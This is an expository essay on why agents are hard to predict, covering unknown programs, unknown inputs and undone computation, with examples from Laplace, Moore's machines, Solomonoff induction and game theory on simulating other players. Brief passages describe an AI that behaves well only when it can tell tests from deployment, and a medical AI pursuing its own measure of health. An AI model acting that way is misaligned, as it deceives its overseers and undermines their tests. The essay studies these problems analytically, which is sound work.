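# Three obstacles to predicting an agent: not knowing its program, not knowing its inputs, and not having done the computation

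## What does a predictor need to know, and what does it need to do?

Predicting an agent means stating what it will do before it does it. An agent, in the broad sense used in philosophy and computer science, is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a shopper, a chess program or a thermostat. Three obstacles account for a large share of failed predictions. The predictor may not know the rule by which the agent turns information into action. The predictor may know the rule but not the information the agent will receive. Or the predictor may know both but not have worked out what follows from them. For example, someone who has a chess program and can see the board it is about to play from still has to work out its next move.

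The usual way to make this exact is to treat the agent as a mathematical function, y = f(x). The agent's *procedure*, f, is the program or rule that fixes an output for every input the agent could receive. Its *observations*, or inputs, are x: everything the procedure receives on a given occasion, including stored memory and any random bits. The output, y, is what the agent does. Counting memory and random bits as part of x is a convention that ensures each input has exactly one output. For example, a program that tosses a coin to choose between two moves could make either move on a given board, but the board and the result of the toss together determine its move. A predictor who has f and x but has not worked out y suffers from *ignorance of computation*.

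Much of the theory of artificial agents starts from this picture. In computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI model, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents it, each action is a function of all previous actions, observations and rewards, so x is the agent's whole history. *Embedded Agency* also describes this picture as an idealization, because an agent that is part of the world it acts on has no clean boundary where inputs enter and outputs leave. The function is a good fit for a program on a server that logs every input, but a rougher fit for a shopper.

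An agent's *policy* is the full table from possible observations to outputs, as opposed to the output on one occasion. A program and its policy contain the same information in a sense, since running the program on every input would fill in the table, but a ten-line program can have a policy too long for anyone to write down. A predictor with the table only has to look up the right row, but one with only the program has to work out the output. The obvious way to do that is *simulation*, which means running the program, or a copy of it, on the inputs in question.

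### Laplace's three conditions

The idea that prediction takes all of this is older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that could predict perfectly. Readers mostly remember the passage, from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), as a statement of determinism, the view that the present state of the universe fixes every later one. The passage also lists what the predictor needs. It must comprehend all the forces at work in nature, know where everything is at one instant, and be "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". The forces correspond to f, the positions to x, and the analysis to the work of computing y from them.

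The need to do the computation is easy to overlook. Harré, in *Pierre Simon de Laplace*, writes that the only obstacle to Laplace's complete knowledge of the world was ignorance of initial conditions. This assumes that the laws are known, which is reasonable for a confident Newtonian, but also that the calculation is no obstacle.

Laplace knew that it was not, and a page later he tells the story of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley had recognized that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then refined the date by working out how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed the comet's path. Astronomers already had the law of gravity and the record of earlier sightings. Clairaut added what Laplace calls "immense calculations", which put the comet's closest approach to the sun near the beginning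 of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed this date.

Anyone who falls short of the vast intelligence has to rely on probabilities, which Laplace took to depend partly on what we know and partly on what we don't. For example, suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, the other two hold only white ones, and somebody is about to draw a ball from C. If you don't know which urn is the black one, the probability that the ball will be black is 1/3. If you learn that A holds white balls, it rises to 1/2, and if you learn that B does too, it rises to 1. Only your knowledge has changed, not the colour of the balls in C, and this is what people mean when they call probability a *degree of belief*.

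Degrees of belief translate into an amount of uncertainty, which information theory measures in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and n equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ n bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the formula is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In Laplace's example, uncertainty about the colour of the ball starts at about 0.92 bits, rises to 1 bit when the predictor learns about urn A, and falls to 0 when the predictor learns about urn B. The rise is correct, because a predictor can learn something true and relevant and become less sure of the answer.

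### The black box and the poker table

Laplace's conditions describe a predictor that has everything it needs. Smaller examples help show what happens when a predictor lacks one thing at a time. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate contraption, takes a ball from the input chute and drops it into one of the output chutes. One reasoner is unsure where the ball will come out because she does not know which machine is in the box. Another knows which machine it is but still cannot tell, because it is too complicated to work through in her head.

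Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same box to open a 2015 paper about the second reasoner's problem. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report*, describes the problem as knowing a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs. Soares and Fallenstein call this *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. They call the first reasoner's problem *environmental uncertainty*.

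Standard probability theory has a place only for the environmental kind. It assumes *logical omniscience*: a reasoner already knows every consequence of what she knows, so that to identify the machine is to know where the ball will go. *Embedded Agency* has a good picture of such a being in Alexei, a video game player who can hold an entire game in his mind. Alexei may wonder which game he is playing. He never wonders what a given game will do when he presses a button. (Several theories try to do without this assumption, and they need a discussion of their own.)

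Soares has applied the same division to poker. Not knowing which cards an opponent holds is environmental uncertainty. Knowing the cards and the rules, but not having worked out which hands the cards can make, is logical uncertainty. The comparison is helpful, but it also exposes a weakness in the terms, because "environmental uncertainty" now covers two of the three obstacles. In the box example it meant not knowing the machine, which is the procedure, and in poker it means not knowing the cards, which are observations.

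Poker players distinguish between not knowing an opponent's program and not knowing their inputs. A columnist for the poker magazine Card Player notes that a player is unsure both of an opponent's cards, which lie face down, and of the opponent's strategy. Glimpsing the cards helps a lot, but only in the current hand. Knowing the opponent's full strategy helps in every hand the two will ever play, but it isn't enough to predict the opponent's next move, which also depends on the cards.

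The black box cannot illustrate uncertainty about an input, because the ball goes in the same way every time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program we know. We might be unsure of the output because we don't know the input, which could depend on a coin toss we did not see. We might also be unsure because we have not had time to work out what the program does, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking alone can settle the question about the digit, but not how the coin landed. Soares and Fallenstein's example fixes the input and varies what the reasoner knows about the machine, while this one fixes the program and varies what the reasoner knows about the input. Together, the two examples cover all three obstacles.

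Ignorance of computation can end without any change to the program or its input. In 2015 Soares described a simple program that takes no input and searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, using fewer than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) symbols. Nobody at the time knew what it would output. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The proof is far shorter than a googol symbols, so if the program searches in a proof language as strong as Lean's, its output is "proof found", as it already was in 2015.

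### The factoring agent

Googol-length searches are awkward to reason about, so it helps to have an agent small enough to work through with pencil and paper. Suppose an agent receives a card with a number that is the product of two different primes, neither of them 2 or 5. The agent finds the smaller prime and turns left if its last digit is 1 or 3, or right if it is 7 or 9. Every prime apart from 2 and 5 ends in one of those four digits, so the rule always gives an answer. Three rows of the agent's policy are left for 21 (3 × 7), right for 77 (7 × 11), and left for 143 (11 × 13).

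Now take the card 8633. The simplest way to find the smaller prime factor is to try the primes in order until one divides 8633 exactly. The first 23 fail. The 24th is 89, and 89 × 97 is 8633. The smaller prime ends in 9, so the agent turns right.

The last digit of the card doesn't help a predictor guess the turn without this work. Two primes whose product ends in 3 must end in 1 and 3 or in 7 and 9, and in either pair the smaller prime could have either ending. So, judging by the last digit alone, the smaller prime of 8633 could end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Two of those endings mean left and two mean right. The same four endings are possible for cards ending in 1, 7 or 9.

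Suppose three people want to predict which way the agent will go. Anna can see the card, 8633, but doesn't know the agent's rule. She could factor the number, but she has no reason to think that its factors matter. Boris knows the rule, but his card is face down. Clara knows the rule and can see her card, but the number on hers has 600 digits and is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. If she tried primes in order, she would have to test roughly 10²⁹⁷ of them. Better methods exist, but according to *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* (路老闆, 2026), nobody had announced factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number, by 5 December 2026.

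Anna, Boris and Clara may well all give the agent a 50% chance of turning left. Anna does so because she has no reason to favour either side. Boris does so because, as far as he knows, the smaller primes on the cards end in the four digits about equally often. If he learned that every card in the pack was a multiple of 3, he would say "left" at once. Clara does so because she has looked for a clue in the digits of her card and found none. They would accept the same bets, and each has one bit of uncertainty about the turn.

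Apart from that single bit, their situations have little in common. If the pack holds 1,024 cards and Boris thinks each equally likely, he is 10 bits uncertain about the card. If Anna thinks every assignment of left and right to those cards equally likely, she is 1,024 bits uncertain about the agent's policy, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies. Clara knows both the rule and the card. By the standard theory she should have no uncertainty about the turn either, because the rule and the card together determine it, but this assumes she has done a calculation that she has not done. Laplace noticed something close to this when he remarked that two people can reach different results from the same data, especially when the question is complicated.

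### Telling the obstacles apart

We can't tell from a predictor's stated probability which obstacle it faces. To find out, we can supply one thing it lacks, such as the agent's program, hold the rest fixed, and see whether it can then predict the agent.

Anna needs the rule, and once she has it, she can get the answer with 24 divisions. Without the rule, a faster computer wouldn't help her, because she wouldn't know what to compute. Boris needs only to turn over the card. Neither a second copy of the rule nor a faster computer would help him. Clara already knows the rule and has seen the card, so she lacks only the result of the computation. A computer might help her if it were fast enough, or if somebody found a good enough method. If someone gives her the smaller prime, she can check it with one division and read off its last digit.

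The test can mislead when a predictor lacks more than one thing. Suppose Anna, who still doesn't know the rule, is looking at Clara's 600-digit card. Telling her the rule removes one obstacle, but she still can't predict the turn because she hasn't done the factoring. To test whether an item matters, we therefore have to give the predictor the other two before adding it. Both the rule and the factoring pass this test for Anna.

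Someone can also overcome ignorance of computation by being told the answer. The person who made Clara's card by multiplying two primes could tell her the smaller one. Clara still differs from Boris, because she could have found her answer by thinking alone, while he could not work out what is on a face-down card however long he thought.

Anna's remedy is the hardest to get in practice, because agents don't usually come with written rules. She may have to stand at the corner, write down each card and each turn, and try to work out the rule from those.

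## What can be predicted by watching an agent whose program is unknown?

Suppose Anna can now read every card and see every turn, and has unlimited computing power. She lacks only the rule. She watches a thousand cards, all with numbers below one million. She thinks of the factoring rule, and it fits all thousand turns.

Another rule fits the cards Anna has seen just as well: do the same for numbers below one million, and turn the opposite way for all other numbers. The two rules disagree on every card from one million up. Seeing one of those cards would show her which rule is wrong, but she could then write another that differs from the true rule from ten million up.

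How much Anna learns from a thousand turns depends on what she believed beforehand. If she started out thinking every policy for the pack of 1,024 cards was equally likely, each new card removes exactly one of her 1,024 bits of uncertainty, the one about that card. After a thousand different cards she has 24 bits left, and she still gives each unseen card a 50% chance of "left". The factoring rule's perfect record doesn't change this, because half of the policies that fit the turns she has seen have the agent turn left on any given unseen card.

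With a fixed pack, Anna can wait for the last 24 cards and complete the table. If new numbers keep coming, she needs some reason to think that the cards she has seen are evidence about the ones she hasn't. Machine learning researchers call this the lack of a "free lunch". Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Anna could assume that the agent has a small memory, or that its program is simple.

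### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956 Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a small machine by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs, without opening it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the button pressed determine its output and its next state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and a coin changes it from locked to unlocked.

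Moore showed that no finite experiment can single out one machine among all possible machines. If an experimenter presses buttons a thousand times, a second machine could give the same thousand outputs while counting the presses, and respond differently after the last one. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, make the same point about testing equipment for faults, noting that without a limit on the number of states, even a very long test might never reach the faulty part.

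But the second machine needs enough states to count to a thousand. If the experimenter knows that the machine she is testing has at most n states, she can rule out rivals of this kind. In a machine with N states, if any sequence of presses distinguishes two states, some sequence of at most N − 1 presses does. Two machines with at most n states each can be treated as one machine with at most 2n states. So if they behave differently from their starting states, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 presses will distinguish them.

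Now suppose the machine has d buttons and a reset that reliably returns it to its starting state. The experimenter can try all d²ⁿ⁻¹ sequences of 2n − 1 presses. Only one pattern of behaviour will fit all the results, so she can then predict the machine from that point on. With two buttons and ten states, this takes 524,288 sequences.

Without a reset, the experimenter can eliminate candidate machines one at a time, using input sequences on which the remaining candidates disagree. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* lists the usual conditions for identifying the whole machine. The machine must be deterministic, no two of its states may behave identically, and every state must be reachable from every other. The experimenter must also know an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine must not change during the test. Someone who only wants to predict the machine's future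 behaviour can drop the reachability condition, since states the machine can no longer reach will not affect what it does.

These experiments are finite, but they can be very long. Moore's example was a combination lock with d buttons and n states, which opens only after one particular sequence of n − 1 presses. The experimenter may have to try all dⁿ⁻¹ combinations. A lock with ten buttons and seven states has a million combinations. Anna is worse off than Moore's experimenter because she doesn't choose the cards. If nobody enters the combination while she is watching, she won't see the lock open.

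The limit on states is nearly useless for a computer. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states.

A good guess about the design helps far more. According to Lee and Yannakakis, checking a machine with d buttons and a reliable reset against a known design of n states takes a number of presses proportional to dn³, provided the machine has no more states than the design. Yannakakis adds that allowing for k extra states multiplies the number of presses by dᵏ. With two buttons, allowing for ten extra states would make the check about a thousand times longer.

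### Preferring simple programs

Anna's other option is to assume that simple programs are more likely than complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a theory of prediction in 1964. In the version presented in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the predictor starts by giving every computable hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. No computer can carry this out exactly, and any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but for now we assume that Anna has no limits on what she can compute.

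Suppose the exception for numbers above one million adds 20 bits to the program. The plain rule then starts with about a million (2²⁰) times the weight of the rule with the exception. After a thousand cards the ratio is still a million to one, because both rules predicted every turn correctly. Anna's observations have eliminated other rules, including very simple ones such as "always turn left", but her confidence that there is no exception comes entirely from the weights she started with.

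In return, she gets a guaranteed limit on her errors. Suppose the true rule takes 500 bits to write down. Sterkenburg measures a prediction's loss as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened, so a 50% guess has a loss of one bit. He proves that a predictor using these weights loses at most 500 bits more in total than someone who knew the rule from the start, however many cards there are. Anna can therefore give the correct turn a probability of 50% or less at most 500 times.

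She can't tell from the guarantee when those mistakes will come. If the exception is real, she will be almost certain of the wrong turn on the first large card and lose about 20 bits on that card alone.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* seems to go too far in calling this way of setting the weights completely objective. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that a suitable choice of machine can make any string as simple as one likes. In a language with the million-card exception built in, the plain rule could be longer than the rule with the exception. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) correctly points out that predictors who start from different languages converge as the data accumulate, but Anna has only a thousand cards, and that may not be enough.

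There may also be reasons to prefer simple hypotheses even if the truth is complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes one such argument by Sterkenburg, based on statistical learning theory, though it also objects that "simplicity" is vague. Such an argument might persuade Anna to try the plain rule first, but it wouldn't give her any evidence about what the agent does above one million.

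### When the agent's surroundings change

Anna knows nothing about the agent except what it does. Would it help to know what the agent is trying to achieve? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who knows that an AI system always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of cause and effect. This observer sees the system's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. She also assumes that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where she has been watching. She doesn't know the rest of the model.

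Bellot and colleagues call the system *weakly predictable* if, after something in the environment changes, the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best choice under any internal model that fits her data. The system is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all decisions but one.

The main example in Bellot and colleagues' paper is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is coded as 0 or 1 and is 1 in 40% of patients. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree perfectly on the original patients but lead to opposite treatment choices for the new ones.

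| Expected share of good outcomes | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can differ because 60% of patients never had a blood pressure of 1 until the drug fixed it there. As with the cards above one million, nobody has seen how these patients respond to either treatment in that condition. In the first model, treatment 1 works for two thirds of them and treatment 0 for none. In the second, treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none.

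The same reasoning bounds treatment 1's lead over treatment 0. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points over all patients. The other 60% could shift that lead by up to 60 points either way, so it lies between −40 and +80, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had a blood pressure of 1, a 20-point lead would have ruled out treatment 0, because the remaining 10% could not have reversed it.

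Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that it is exact when the change fixes known variables at known values. Whenever the condition fails, two internal models fit all the data but imply different best decisions. Watching the system in several environments can narrow the range of possibilities. But if the system learns that some part of its environment will work differently but not how, the observer can't rule out anything, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

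The observer also has to know what the system is maximizing. Suppose the medical AI has come to pursue its own measure of health instead of the official one, and at least 90% of outcomes that are good by the official measure are also good by the AI's. The lower limit on treatment 1's lead then falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows of no connection between the two measures, the limit falls to −100, which is the lowest the lead could be anyway.

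These results apply to an observer who doesn't treat any internal model as more likely than another. She could predict more by assuming that the simpler model is correct, but she would then be making the same kind of assumption as Anna.

### The table and the algorithm

Suppose Anna gets the agent's complete policy. She can predict every turn, but she still doesn't know which program the agent runs, because many programs produce the same policy. One might try primes from 2 upwards, while another might try them downwards from the square root of the number on the card. On card 8633, which is 89 × 97, the first program needs 24 divisions and the second needs one, because 89 is the largest prime below the square root. On 8637, which is 3 × 2879, the first needs two and the second needs 23.

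The two programs are equally good for predicting which way the agent will turn. Anna needs to tell them apart only if she cares how long the agent will take. The time is then part of the output she is predicting, so the two programs have different tables.

Programs with the same table can also differ in what they reveal about the agent's aims. One program might score each option and pick the one with the highest score, while another looks up the same choices in a list. Someone who reads the first program has at least found a candidate for what the agent is trying to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the table alone doesn't provide one.

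Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy, and so can predict everything the person does. The observer wants to split the policy into a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

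For example, suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. He may want to be rich and overestimate his chances, or he may want only to buy tickets. He may also want nothing and buy them anyway, or want never to buy one and always do the opposite of what he wants. All four explanations predict the same purchases.

A preference for simple programs, which helped Anna choose between two rules, doesn't help here. Any account of the man has to contain enough information to produce his policy, and a few short steps can turn that policy into an account on which he wants to do exactly what he does, or one on which he wants nothing. These odd accounts are therefore among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length, so an account on which he wants to be rich is about as simple as one on which he wants to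 be poor and is very bad at achieving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer than the odd ones because it has to specify exactly how strong each of the man's biases is.

Someone who only wants to predict whether he will buy a ticket on Friday doesn't need to choose between these accounts, but someone who wants to help him does, because the accounts disagree about what would count as help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people nevertheless often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. They conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that go beyond simplicity and that people did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest that a machine would also need some of them to infer what people want from what they do.

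## What does someone who has the program but not the inputs know?

Boris's problem is the reverse of Anna's. He knows the factoring rule, so he doesn't need to infer it from past turns, but his card is face down. He can try the rule on as many numbers as he likes without learning which one is on the card.

Suppose the pack holds 1,000 cards and each is equally likely to be the one on the table. Boris factors all 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 lead to a right turn and 480 to a left turn. He now knows how the agent would turn for every card in the pack, but until he learns something about the card on the table, he can do no better than assign a 52% probability to a right turn.

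How much the hidden card matters depends on the policy. If all 1,000 cards led to a right turn, Boris could predict the turn with certainty without seeing the card. Similarly, someone who knows that a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and that the room is freezing can predict that the heating will come on without knowing the exact temperature.

With a billion cards, Boris could factor a random sample. A thousand cards would usually give him the share of right turns to within about three percentage points. But if the agent did something quite different on one card in a million, a sample of a thousand would almost certainly include none of those cards.

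### What an action reveals about the input

Suppose the agent turns right while the card is still face down. Boris can rule out the 480 cards that lead to a left turn. His uncertainty about the card falls from log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97 bits to log₂ 520 ≈ 9.02 bits, so he gains about 0.94 bits of information. If the agent had turned left, 480 cards would have remained possible, and he would have gained about 1.06 bits.

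Weighted by their probabilities, these gains average 0.999 bits, which equals Boris's uncertainty about the turn before he saw it. The two figures must match because the card determines the turn, so all of his uncertainty about the turn comes from his uncertainty about the card. Therefore, if an agent's action is easy to predict without its input, the action reveals little about the input on average. If 990 of the 1,000 cards led to a right turn, seeing a right turn would give Boris only 0.01 bits. A left turn would give him 6.6 bits, but he would rarely see one.

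An agent's action therefore reveals its observation only as far as the agent would have acted differently after other observations. A poker player who raises with every hand reveals nothing by raising. The factoring agent can turn only two ways, so its turn reveals at most one bit on average, and Boris would need almost ten to identify the card. Watching the agent read the same card again wouldn't help, because it would turn the same way. A second agent with a different rule might help. For example, if it chose its turn by the last digit of the larger prime, its turn on the same card could rule out some of the remaining 520.

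Boris can make these inferences only because he knows the rule. If Anna thinks every policy is equally likely, a turn gives her no information about a face-down card.

### Private coin tosses

If a program tosses coins, the results are among its inputs. A predictor who knows the program and every other input, but can't see the tosses, can work out the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take.

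Game theorists call a definite plan of action a *pure strategy*, and a set of probabilities over such plans a *mixed strategy*. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before moving. It assumes that the simulation also predicts the result of any random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) calls this *pure-strategy simulation*. It drops the assumption and studies *mixed-strategy simulation*, which reveals only the probabilities. Pure-strategy simulation suits a program whose random numbers come from a stored seed that the simulator can copy, while mixed-strategy simulation suits one that draws on a physical source of noise.

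Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can simulate it. If the robot picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice learns only those probabilities from mixed-strategy simulation, and they are useless to her. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the move the robot is about to make, so she wins every time.

Bob could instead build three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, and pick one at random. Before Alice simulates, each move is as likely as it was with the single robot. But either kind of simulation now reveals the move, because Bob made the random choice before Alice looked, and its result is part of the program she simulates. Mixed-strategy simulation can't reveal a randomly chosen move only when the robot itself makes the choice.

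Alice might also estimate the probabilities by running a copy of the robot many times. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes games in which a simulator may test an agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. If the agent misbehaves with some fixed probability, its chance of passing every test falls exponentially with the number of tests. An agent that misbehaves one time in ten has about a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 tests, but one that misbehaves one time in a thousand has a 95% chance. The tests also give an agent that would prefer to misbehave a reason to behave well most of the time.

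All this assumes that the agent can't tell a test from the real thing, an assumption Kovařík and colleagues list among the limitations of their approach. An agent that can tell them apart has different inputs in the two cases, so its good behaviour in tests shows only how it responds to test inputs, not how it responds to the real inputs that matter.

### A robot that cooperates five times in six

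Bob wants to be unpredictable in rock-paper-scissors, but in many other situations he wants Alice to be able to predict him, because otherwise she won't deal with him. The main example in the 2024 paper is a game like this, in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment. If she does and the robot cooperates, they make $40,000 and split it equally. The robot can instead defect and keep her money. The table gives Alice's payoff first, in thousands of dollars.

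| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the robot, Bob does better when it defects. She can see this, so she walks out and both get nothing. She walks out in the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

Now let Alice simulate the robot, which lowers her payoff by 2. It isn't stable for her to always simulate and for Bob to always send a cooperative robot. If Alice were sure the robot would cooperate, she would trust it without simulating, and if Bob knew she would do that, he would send a robot that defects.

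With pure-strategy simulation, there is an equilibrium in between. Suppose the robot defects with probability d. If Alice trusts it blindly, she expects 20 − 120d. If she simulates it and trusts it only when she sees that it will cooperate, she expects 20(1 − d) − 2, or 18 − 20d. The two are equal when d is 2%. Bob gets 20 from a cooperating robot whether or not Alice simulates. He gets 100 from a defecting robot if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates, so he is indifferent between the two robots when she simulates 80% of the time. On average, Alice then earns 17.6 and Bob earns 20.

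Alice wouldn't simulate more often if simulation were cheaper. At a cost of 1, the robot would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate 80% of the time, because at that rate Bob no longer gains from having the robot defect. The old equilibrium also remains, because if Alice is certain that the robot will defect, she has no reason to pay 2 to confirm it, and she walks out as before.

In 2023 Kovařík and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if Bob could commit to one action. Except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, pure-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating subtracts little enough from the simulating player's payoff.

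With mixed-strategy simulation, the arrangement fails. Suppose Bob replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates the new robot, she learns the 99% but not what it will do this time. Trusting it is still worth 18.8 to her on average, so she trusts it, and Bob gains from the occasional theft.

Bob can go further. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it is worth 120p − 100 to Alice, so she recovers the 2 she spends on simulating only if p is at least 102/120, or 85%. But she has already spent the 2 when she decides whether to trust, so she will trust any robot for which 120p − 100 is at least 0. Bob can therefore lower p to 100/120, about 83.3%. (At that value Alice is indifferent, and Kovařík and colleagues assume that she then does what Bob prefers. Without this assumption, he could set p slightly higher.) Bob makes 33.3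 on average each time she trusts this robot, compared with 20 from a fully cooperative one.

Alice now expects to break even after simulating, but the cost of the simulation would leave her with an expected loss of 2, so she doesn't simulate. She walks out instead, because her only other option is to trust Bob blindly, and he would exploit that.

If Alice could also see the draw, she would trust the same robot five times in six, walk out on the sixth, and earn about 14.7 after paying for the simulation. Bob would make 16.7, less than he gets from a robot that always cooperates, so he would have no reason to build this one. Alice knows the whole program in both cases, but her trust depends on whether she can also see one hidden input.

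The same failure occurs with other payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues consider games where Bob's robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, and never picks a response when another would be better for both players. They prove that mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players in any such game. The trust game is equivalent to a game of this kind, because the robot's choice matters only if Alice has trusted it. The robot can treat Alice just well enough to get her to do what Bob wants, and badly if she does anything else. She then gets no more than she could have secured without simulating, so she won't pay to simulate.

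### When knowing the probabilities is enough

Alice does better if she can trust the robot a little. Suppose she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, and the robot can't tell whether she has. With this *partial trust*, cooperation pays each 10, while defection costs Alice 25 and earns Bob 25.

Bob again starts with a fully cooperative robot and lowers p, but this time he has to stop sooner, when p is 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that point full trust, worth 120p − 100 to Alice, and partial trust, worth 35p − 25, are equal. Below it she would switch to partial trust, and Bob's average profit from a robot she has simulated would drop from about 29 to about 12. At 88.2% Alice still expects to make 5.9 from trusting the robot, enough to make simulation worth paying for.

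In the equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. After costs, she makes about 3.4 on average and Bob makes about 17.2. Alice's average is much lower than with pure-strategy simulation but better than walking out. The general theorem requires partial trust to have a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust (here 10 to 25, against 20 to 100). It also requires Bob's reward for cooperating under full trust to be large enough.

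Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when Alice and Bob have to choose the same project before the question of trust comes up. Suppose each has a favourite. Bob usually picks Alice's but sometimes picks his own, and she sometimes simulates to find out which. She still can't see whether the robot will cheat her this time, but she no longer risks choosing the wrong project. Kovařík and colleagues note that this equilibrium is fragile. If Bob picked his own favourite too often, Alice would simulate every time. He would then always pick it, and she would learn nothing from simulating.

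In other cases, both players are better off if Alice can't see the random draw. In an example from the 2023 paper, the two can form a start-up that will earn each of them 100. Bob then puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send Alice to jail, so she doesn't try to steal the money. If she had cheap pure-strategy simulation, she could predict the password and take his share. Bob would expect this and refuse to join the start-up, which would leave both worse off. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice would learn only that Bob picks his password at random. Kovařík and colleagues build on this example to prove that in some games mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off but pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

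They found no simple rule for telling which games these are. Deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

### Visible programs and private information

The hidden input can be a random draw or a fact that one player knows and the other doesn't. Earlier work on programs that read each other's source code mostly left out such private information. It showed, for example, that two programs can sustain cooperation if each cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, asked what happens when the programs are visible but the players also have private information.

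Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1, the winner takes all of it, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one.

Country 1 can read country 2's program, which accepts any offer at least as good as fighting. But it doesn't know whether fighting is worth 0.6 or 0.2 to country 2, so it is in the same position as Boris. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2's army is strong. Offering 0.6 would certainly avoid war and leave country 1 with 0.4. Offering 0.2 would leave it with 0.8 if the army is weak and lead to a war worth 0.2 to it if the army is strong, for an average of 0.44. So country 1 offers 0.2. If country 2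 is strong, it refuses, and country 1 learns of its strength too late to avoid war.

A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If it knew the right place, it would offer 0.6 and then attack anyway. That would leave country 2 with less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

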